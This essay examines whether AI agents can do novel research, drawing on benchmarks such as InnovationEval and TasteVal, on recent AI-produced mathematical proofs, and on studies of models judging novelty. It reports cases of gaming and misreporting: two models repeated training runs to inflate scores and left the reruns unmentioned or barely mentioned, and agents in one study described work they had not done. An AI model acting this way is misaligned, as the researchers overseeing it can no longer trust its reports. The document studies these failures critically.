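A clearer case of an agent giving up on a good idea comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a way of improving a language model after pretraining. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1's training data probably included information about SDPO. The agent tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments, although SDPO is known to work.

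After the agents with unpublished questions dropped their best ideas, they rarely went back to look for others. Their own AI reviewers never recommended accepting a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have handed the question to a copy with an empty history, but they mostly used copies for other work. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

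In a repeat of the detector task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, used up the same budget in just over two days. Most of the budget went to small experiments as the agent moved between hypotheses. But it found a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas the first agent had mostly created such changes artificially.

The paper's co-authors disagree about why the agents failed. The paper describes a lack of creative problem solving, because the agents had good ideas at first but couldn't find new ones when those failed. Some co-authors instead see faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents became stuck on an early conclusion. A scaffold could break a lock-in by restarting the agent with an empty history, but that wouldn't help an agent with no further ideas. Neither agent started again, so the experiment can't settle the question. The agents also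 had to hand in a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

Station's Supervisor addresses the first half of this failure by stopping agents from dropping a direction after one bad result. The agents with unpublished questions also had a minimum exploration period, but that rule was weaker because a copy of the agent could declare the exploration sufficient. A ban on switching could make the second half worse by keeping an agent on a dead end. Station limits this harm by running six agents, so one bad commitment occupies one of them for 60 ticks while the others continue.

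### When the idea is already known

InnovationEval gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen SDPO. The goal was a score, so the test covers finding new methods but not choosing new goals. Any method that beat the strong existing baseline would have counted.

Sol's method, which seems to combine known techniques, achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement and made training much slower. The figure was 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that the task didn't allow. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

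Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye therefore had to check everything by hand, which removes some of the benefit of delegating research. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found no significant cheating of this kind in its log analysis, and its agents reported negative results in great detail.

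Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training should have found the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by using a partial version of SDPO without crediting it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So even when agents had access to the idea, they had trouble making it work as well as its inventors did.

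If an agent can't fully reproduce a method from its description, a low score elsewhere doesn't show that it lacked the idea. This difficulty with reproduction also qualifies the finding that agents can do all the engineering that research requires. Agents can fix broken servers and run hundreds of experiments without help, but getting a new method to work also means deciding whether a poor result comes from the idea, the settings or a bug.

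Owen and Bye compare the agents with SDPO's published result, not with people given the same instructions and computing time. People also find this kind of work hard. The survey of agent swarms cites PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, on which human researchers scored 41% and the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% on the same subset.

### Why the tests disagree

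The results from Station and the two unpublished questions seem to support opposite answers. Model strength doesn't explain the difference, because Opus 4.8 took part in both. The tests differ in what the agents received and what counted as success.

| Test | What the agents received | What counted as success | Who judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station's rediscovery tasks | A published paper's question and working materials | The share of the paper's findings recovered | GPT-5.5, with a fixed checklist | 3 papers, 3 runs each |
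| Unpublished papers | The question and some background | A paper worth accepting at a leading conference | The people who had posed the question | 2 papers |
| InnovationEval | A baseline and a score to improve | The share of a human method's gain | The score, checked by researchers | 1 method |
| EurekaBench | A puzzling observation and a simulator | Accurate predictions and answers to insight questions | Program tests and two AI judges | 26 problems |

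A checklist gives partial credit, while a conference reviewer judges whether the whole paper is worth publishing. A report that recovered six of the planning paper's 11 claims would score 55% on Station's scale, but a reviewer could still reject it for missing the main point. The agents given the unpublished questions might also have earned some credit on a checklist, since their first ideas resembled the authors'. Nobody has asked conference reviewers to judge Station's reports or applied a checklist to the rejected papers, so it is unknown how much the grading method affects the results.

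The results also depend on which findings count. Station gets no credit for a discovery that the original paper didn't make. EurekaBench's experts drew many of their questions from the human solutions, which favours the humans in the comparison, and those solutions took far longer than four hours. But its AI judges may be too generous to agents, because the judges could run further experiments to work out what a mechanism implies. When Geng and colleagues took away the simulator, Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. A fusion researcher thought Fable 5.1's submission was the best of those they had seen, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

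The judges have biases too. The researchers who rejected the two papers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But they gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and scores that low are unlikely to be a matter of taste. Station's automatic judge agreed on 64 of 66 decisions with an author of the planning paper who didn't know which system had written each report, which is good evidence that the judge applied the checklist correctly for that paper.

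Evidence from two papers or a single training method leaves a lot of room for chance, but the study of 936 agents is much larger. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was less novel but more rigorous than human research. The two rejected papers were also careful but lacked novelty. Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty about its limitations but found almost nothing original in it.

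Most of these tests also used models that companies have since replaced. EurekaBench included several generations of models, and its results suggest that insight can improve quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.9% for insight and Fable 5.1 scored 42.4%, while their predictive accuracy differed by less than five points. OpenAI's insight scores rose less, from 25.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra did break the basic scientific constraints on only ten of the 26 problems, though, fewer than any other agent.

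## What do AI's recent mathematical and scientific results show about novelty?

Most of those tests measured how much of a known answer an agent could recover. In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced them, and the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

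*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems. It did not choose them, and it made progress on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so those results did not need a scaffold that keeps an archive or rewards novelty.

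About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People then only need to confirm that the Lean theorem is the one they care about. For one major result, the theorem's statement is nine lines long. Proofs without this check are more likely to contain errors. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 and repaired 14.

A proof either works or doesn't, and unlike the benchmarks that agents improve on step by step, these problems seldom have a score showing how close a failed attempt came. This leaves hill climbing little to work with, yet the model reached some goals that experts had pursued for decades. That counts against a strong reading of Lehman and Stanley's theory. However, the model failed on nine problems in ten, which is consistent with their claim that no method can reliably reach one particular ambitious target.

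### A new code for an old conjecture

The release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3 and x₂ − x₃ = 1, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, like hours on a clock. If some set of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because once you guess x₁ you can work out the rest from the equations. If 1% of the equations are wrong, this method breaks down, because a chain of 100 equations contains a wrong one about 63% of the time.

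Khot conjectured that, for large enough p, it is then NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1% of the equations, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other notoriously difficult problems. The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard too.

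A proof has to translate a problem already known to be hard into equations like these. The usual approach writes a possible solution in a very redundant form, called a code, so that comparing two places at a time is enough to detect a wrong solution. Earlier attempts with two standard codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, did not lead to a proof.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, has worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages she sent on the night of the release. She described a "completely new bizarre code" and "some alien craziness", and complained that the paper cites earlier work without explaining why it applies. She then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts. A later talk abstract, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes the innovation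 as "Hadamard with a noise test". A noise test checks whether a code gives matching values at two places that differ slightly.

The code probably seemed strange at first partly because of the writing, since it now has a description in terms specialists recognise. It is still a new construction, and it gets past the point where older codes failed. Moshkovitz suspects that a proof using a more natural code may also exist, which would mean the model found a route people would not have tried first.

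Experts seem to have had an easier time with another AI proof. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says, roughly, that a quantum computer has no dramatic advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it using an internal Claude model and told Aaronson several weeks before announcing the proof in early November. When Aaronson wrote about it days after the announcement, four researchers had written a readable exposition. Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved the conjecture within some years.

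### Surprising answers and new methods

In late November an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about how many steps it takes to get between corners of a flat-sided shape by walking along its edges. A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, and you can get from any corner to any other in at most 3 steps. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, here 6 − 3 = 3, is always enough steps. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, because it also moves from corner to corner along edges.

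Francisco Santos refuted Hirsch's version in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then turned to whether some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions is always enough, and they disagreed about the answer, as Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The model constructed shapes for which no polynomial is enough. It therefore had to work out which side was right as well as find the argument, and going from a 5% excess to faster-than-polynomial growth is too large a step to count as tuning Santos's example.

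A very surprising result can come from an unsurprising method. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is stronger. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote an assessment of its originality as "nothing much".

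Other results used more novel methods. A new algorithm multiplies n×n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and Aaronson calls its approach completely different from the one behind the previous record of about n^2.37. AlphaEvolve, by comparison, improved a search program that people had given it. Another paper answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

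### Whose idea was it?

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its idea is new. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate the announcement set off about how much of the credit belonged to people.

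The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports Buckmaster's account that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out, which still took a great deal of difficult mathematics. If OpenAI is right, two groups arrived at similar ideas at about the same time, so the approach was probably within the field's reach. Either way, the result is weaker evidence of a novel idea than the code in the Unique Games proof, for which no one has reported a human precursor of this kind.

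A similar dispute arose in biology. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The goal was looser than proving a stated theorem, because nobody could specify in advance exactly what the agents should find.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

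Neither account establishes how new the discovery was. If the agents found the system independently, they can recognise something specialists also consider worth studying, but specialists already knew about it. The looser goal also made success harder to judge. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does, whereas a mathematical question is resolved once the proof is finished.

### Does solving the problem count as understanding it?

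In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics. But they argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. They fear that a flood of rushed solutions will leave nobody to do this work. They add that people also learn to ask new questions through years of training, which a supply of finished answers can't replace.

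Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and that neither attitude is wrong. Gowers runs a group that tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them, and he concedes that language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights.

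The Unique Games proof partly supports the medallists. OpenAI published a correct argument that experts could hardly read. After a month of work, Moshkovitz needed three hours to explain the new code and why the old ones had failed, and did not reach the proof that the new code catches wrong solutions. But people could extract the proof's insight, and Khot himself was among those who learned from it. By the definition from Hughes and colleagues, the proof was both novel and learnable.

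There is a strong case for calling this creative. Few people would have questioned the creativity of a graduate student who invented the code, and applying a stricter test to a model seems unfair. The objection that the model only combined familiar parts would also rule out the transformer, which reused earlier components.

Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen draws a different conclusion in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen argues that if machines with enough compute can solve celebrated problems, then we have learned that those problems did not need exceptional human ingenuity. The two views differ mostly over what "creativity" means. Both accept that models can supply the missing idea in a hard proof, which is what automating research would need from them at this stage.

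Understanding may also be a separate ability that lags behind. In EurekaBench, agents came close to scientists at predicting but not at explaining. Geng and colleagues cite the medallists' declaration as part of the motivation for EurekaBench.

### Could a model of 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This would avoid the disputes over credit, because the model could not have read the answer and everyone agrees on what the answer is.

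Much of the material for general relativity already existed in 1911. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A model would have to recognise that these belonged together. It would also need a reason to look for a new theory of gravity, since Newton's worked almost perfectly.

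How much the test reveals therefore depends on the prompt. Asking for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity gives the model Einstein's question, so success would show that it can find very new means to a given end. Giving it the literature of 1911 and asking what physicists should work on would also test its choice of ends. A failure would be hard to interpret with either prompt, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of the amount today's models train on, and a model trained on so little might be weak in general.

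Researchers have tried the same idea on a much smaller scale, such as in Artiles and colleagues' test on papers from 2025 and Station's rediscovery tasks. Both covered a gap of months or a few years within one field, and Station was given the question.

### Who chose the question?

For most of these results, the goal is easy to trace to particular people.

| Result | Who set the goal | What shows that it succeeded |
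|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot, in 2002 | A Lean proof |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Researchers in optimization, after Hirsch's question of 1957 | A Lean proof |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, in 2009 | A Lean proof, which experts have also understood |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Mathematicians, with a prize offered since 2000 | A computer-checked proof |
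| CRISPR-like enzyme system | Anthropic | Laboratory work, which still has to establish its function |

Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that many of the recent AI results concern questions he posed or studied over the years. This is because companies select famous open questions, which make convincing demonstrations. Nobody asked the models to come up with questions, so these results don't show whether they could have thought of good ones.

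Some tasks have been more open-ended. In a search for weaknesses in cryptography, Anthropic told Claude to skip the easy finds and do proper research until it had something hard, according to the prompts Willison (2026) quotes. People chose the field and the standard, and the model chose which weaknesses to pursue. The model had more freedom than it would have when working on a given conjecture, but people still knew in advance that they wanted a working attack.

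Models also set themselves smaller goals on the way to a proof. One paper in the October release shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof avoids a step on which earlier efforts had stalled, and it depends on two other new results from the same release. If the model itself decided that it needed those results, it posed research-level problems, though only to reach a goal that people had given it.

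*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) summarises a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. The report lists identifying promising questions and providing key ideas among the tasks for which human expertise will remain essential. The Unique Games proof is already a counterexample to the claim about key ideas, at least for some problems. None of the results in the table tests the claim about questions.

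Testing whether a model can pose good questions would be slow, because a question's value becomes clear through what people do with it. Khot's conjecture was valuable for more than twenty years before anyone proved it, since so many other results followed from it, and in 2014 Khot won a major prize in computer science largely for posing it. Aaronson recalls that some experts and graduate students built whole research programmes around the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. No Lean proof could have shown that these were the right questions to ask when they were posed in 2002 and 2009. Researchers would also need time to build on a conjecture that a model posed this autumn.

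## Do agents lack ideas or judgment, and can training supply what is missing?

A model's good conjecture helps research only if the model or someone else picks it out from the model's other suggestions. Generating directions and choosing among them are separate skills, and an agent can fail at either. The agents that worked on two unpublished papers seemed to run out of ideas, since they found no new approach after poor early results put them off their first ones. By contrast, *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze task in which search programs proposed the approach that works best, then dropped it because its first runs were unstable.

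A lack of ideas and a lack of judgment are easy to confuse because both end in a result with no good idea in it. Finding out whether the agent ever had one requires reading its log, and even that can be misleading, because a model already chooses among possible ideas as it generates text. When Juneja and colleagues asked a model for its next hypothesis, it usually gave the most probable one, such as a small change to the learning rate, and other ideas it could have produced never appeared.

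The remedy depends on whether an agent lacks ideas or judgment. As an invented example, suppose one in 100 of an agent's proposals is good. If its judge approves 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones, about one approved proposal in 67 is good. If the judge instead approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, one in 12 is good. Generating ten times as many proposals changes neither ratio, so the agent with the weaker judge still needs over five times as many experiments for each success.

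### Efficient experiments on a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not picking problems. Its eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. They are open-ended in the sense that the best possible score is far beyond what experts reach. The model under test only describes experiments in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out on a single graphics card. Each run has 40 hours of computing and five days in total.

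Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 10 to reach the same score, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If anything, the comparison favours people, because it uses their best attempt but the model's average over several runs.

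Final scores have improved much more slowly. The leading models' margin over a naive solution, as a fraction of the experts' margin, doubles about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both figures can be right because gains usually get harder to find during a run. If an expert spends half the time on the last few points, a model that finishes only slightly ahead may have reached the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month figure therefore describes how quickly models match experts' results, and is weak evidence of how far they exceed them.

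Choosing experiments efficiently is only part of the taste that open-ended research needs. In TasteVal, someone else has picked the problem, and a fast, reliable score shows the model how it is doing. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how they calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never tried the tasks with the score hidden, so they might have slowed down too.

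Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty. None contained a structural component missing from the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of those, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed one of the parts. The tasks apparently don't require invention, so they can't show whether models lack it. The experts had one clear advantage in judgment. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

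Models seem to be worse at choosing research questions than at designing studies to answer them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the reverse. It had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test measures how well a model predicts what people will do, though, so a better approach that nobody tried counts as a miss.

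### Models as judges of novelty

Without a score, an automated researcher needs some other way to rate its ideas, and many systems ask a language model. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested how reliable these ratings are, using reviewers' comments on ICLR 2026 submissions as evidence of novelty. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was among the top tenth in its area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions, so the models judged only clear cases.

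The researchers added ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt, and assumed these were less novel than the best papers. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from the model. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, while the strongest judge had chosen the model's idea or called a tie in 25.

Sternlicht and colleagues then varied the judges' instructions. The table shows how well three of the six judges sorted the human ideas into novel and not novel, scored out of 100 with both groups weighted equally.

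| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of novelty, with a warning against trivial contributions | 80.5 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| The same without the warning | 73.9 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
| No definition of novelty | 81.2 | 74.0 | 61.4 |

Removing the warning turned the worst of these three judges into the best. The judges were even less stable when choosing the more novel of two ideas. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Showing judges related papers or letting them reason longer helped little, and GPT-5.4 did better with less reasoning. Two systems built specifically to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest judge with an ordinary prompt.

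The assumption about model-written ideas could be wrong in some cases, but that wouldn't explain the instability, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. Newer judges may be more consistent than the ones Sternlicht and colleagues used, whose training data all ended before the conference deadline. Until someone tests newer judges, a system's reported gain in novelty may come from the wording of its judge's prompt.

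The errors also seem to favour model-written ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* reports that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred questions based on the authors' own work. Reading a judge's explanation does little to reveal these errors. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) found that models give reasons much like those of human reviewers but still reach different verdicts.

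People find this kind of judgment difficult too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. To get reliable answers, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgments made with strong confidence. They estimate that even after these steps, researchers agree 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

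### A search with nothing to reward

*Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026) reports a talk in which Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, argues that search is the easy part. Reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person would try, as AlphaGo did with Move 37, provided someone can measure progress. Winning provides that measure in Go, but much of the work in science is deciding what counts as progress. Raileanu would therefore reward candidates for novelty, diversity and interest as well as performance. Nobody has a good measure of the first three, or a good way to tell whether a dead end is promising. For now, she suggests letting a language model judge what is interesting, as OMNI does.

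Sternlicht and colleagues' results show how unreliable that stopgap is. A promising dead end is harder to reward than novelty, because its value depends on what someone later builds on it. One option is to give credit later, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does when it rates a coding agent by how well its descendants perform. That works when each descendant can be tested quickly, but a research idea may take years to show its value.

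People do open-ended research without an accurate signal, so the argument doesn't show that machines need one. A model's judgment may only have to be somewhat better than chance if the system uses several judges that make different mistakes.

### Practice on generated research tasks

Raileanu also proposes making agents better at discovery in general by training them on a very large number of research tasks. In the talk, Raileanu put the number at more than 400 million and called their source DiscoBench. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the generator DiscoGen and uses the name DiscoBench for a small, fixed set of test tasks.

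To create a task, DiscoGen picks an area such as image classification, the parts of the algorithm that the agent must write (the loss function, for example), some datasets for experiments and some hidden datasets for the final test. The number of tasks comes from the combinations. For an area with *m* parts, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the underlying code, it is

N = 2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

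The 2 counts the choice between starting from working code and starting from an empty file, and the 3 counts the choice between aiming for performance, speed or energy use. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part. The second counts the ways to assign each dataset to experiments, the final test or neither, with at least one dataset for experiments and at least one for the final test. Predicting greenhouse gases, with two parts, four datasets and one version of the code, gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

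The total has grown to about 99 billion tasks, but about 98% of them come from one of the 14 areas, in which several agents learn together. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing areas evenly, which gives more variety than one would expect from the total.

In their first, small training experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote a research agent's instructions 30 times based on the agent's results. The agent's own model, DeepSeek-V3.2, stayed the same. The agent practised on either one task or up to 30 different ones. The table gives the agent's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, on hidden datasets in the DiscoBench tasks.

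| Different practice tasks | Areas it had practised in | Areas it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

By the usual Elo formula, the agent that practised on 30 tasks would win about 64% of comparisons in familiar areas with the agent that practised on one task. In unfamiliar areas it would win about 56%, a lead within the margin of error. The result is encouraging, but it comes from better instructions and 30 tasks, and nobody has yet reported training a model's weights on millions of tasks. In a separate test, none of three open-weight models consistently beat standard algorithms written by people.

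People also chose the areas, the datasets and the measures of success, so the practice teaches agents to find new methods for existing goals but may not help them choose goals. One of the creators of *TASTE* wrote on the forum LessWrong that it is unclear how well training on one kind of hard-to-check research carries over to other kinds, and that models would probably already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

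### Sampling ideas and learning from experts

ARTS, a system built by Juneja and colleagues, addresses both skills. To get more varied ideas, it has a model list several hypotheses and state a probability for each. A separate program draws one at random, because the model tends to pick the first on its list. Later in a search, the system asks for less probable hypotheses. Like giving agents different personalities, this brings out ideas that the model could produce but normally wouldn't.

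ARTS aims to improve judgment by having the model read the code and training curves from earlier experiments and decide whether a poor result came from a bad idea or a bad attempt at it. For example, an untuned transformer can score below a well-tuned network with an older architecture. ARTS was the best method on 16 of 22 machine-learning tasks, and its average score was 15.3% higher than that of the leading methods.

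The maze task suggests that judgment can be harder than coming up with ideas. The successful approach gives the network a memory. When OpenAI's o3 chose the experiments, ARTS kept returning to this idea but drifted away from it as its history grew. A much smaller model, trained on the search's results while the search was running, came back to the idea, refined it and got the best score. Station's rule against dropping a direction early is similarly meant to keep agents working on an idea. People had already found this solution, so the model was recovering a known good idea.

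Researchers can also train the judge itself. Bao and colleagues used ratings from their survey of scientists to train a 14-billion-parameter model to predict which of two hypotheses a given scientist would rate higher. For novelty, it was right 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science, while the existing judges and measures they tested were near chance. Two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time, though that is a different task. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports a similar result from training on journals' publication decisions. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management, and models trained on those decisions did better.

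So models can learn some taste from records of what experts thought. But ratings of untested hypotheses capture first impressions, and Claude's proposals lost their early lead in novelty over researchers' proposals after people carried the proposals out. A model trained on publication decisions learns to reject whatever journals reject, which may include the dead ends that Raileanu wants to keep.

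### People choose the direction

A laboratory could avoid the problem by letting people choose the direction. *Into the Unknown* tests this arrangement. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

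A good direction was therefore not enough. Supplying one worked much better in mathematics, where people provided the conjectures and a computer could check many of the proofs. Without automatic checks, people have to verify the work as well as direct it, and verifying may take more of their time than choosing the direction did.

### Taste in the forecasts

Forecasters care about research taste because it yields more progress from each experiment. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes the argument in the scenario *AI 2027* that faster coding soon brings sharply diminishing returns unless experiments are also better chosen, because experiments still need hardware and time.

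In the AI Futures Project's model, a "taste-only singularity" can occur, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of the speed of AI research take less time than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, assumes that taste doubles with every 8 points or so on a general index of AI capability. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measurements, it doubles every 4.6 points. When they put their measurements into the model, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

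Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at choosing experiments, but TasteVal doesn't measure how well they choose problems.

The date of automation therefore depends on what agents lack. If they mostly lack ideas, companies can get more by sampling more and combining different models, and automation would get closer as computing gets cheaper. If they lack judgment about experiments, TasteVal suggests the gap is closing within months, at least where results are quick to check. Judgment about which problems matter could take much longer, because the evidence needed to train it arrives slowly.

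If people kept that last job, AI research could still become much faster, but it would be less likely to keep accelerating on its own. Jaffe and Sherburn also added their result to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who give a plausible range for how strongly improvements in researchers speed up progress. In the model, progress in a fully automated laboratory sustains itself over most of that range. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, this happens only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A laboratory in which a few people direct thousands of agents would spend far less than a third on those people, but by Amdahl's law they could still limit its pace.
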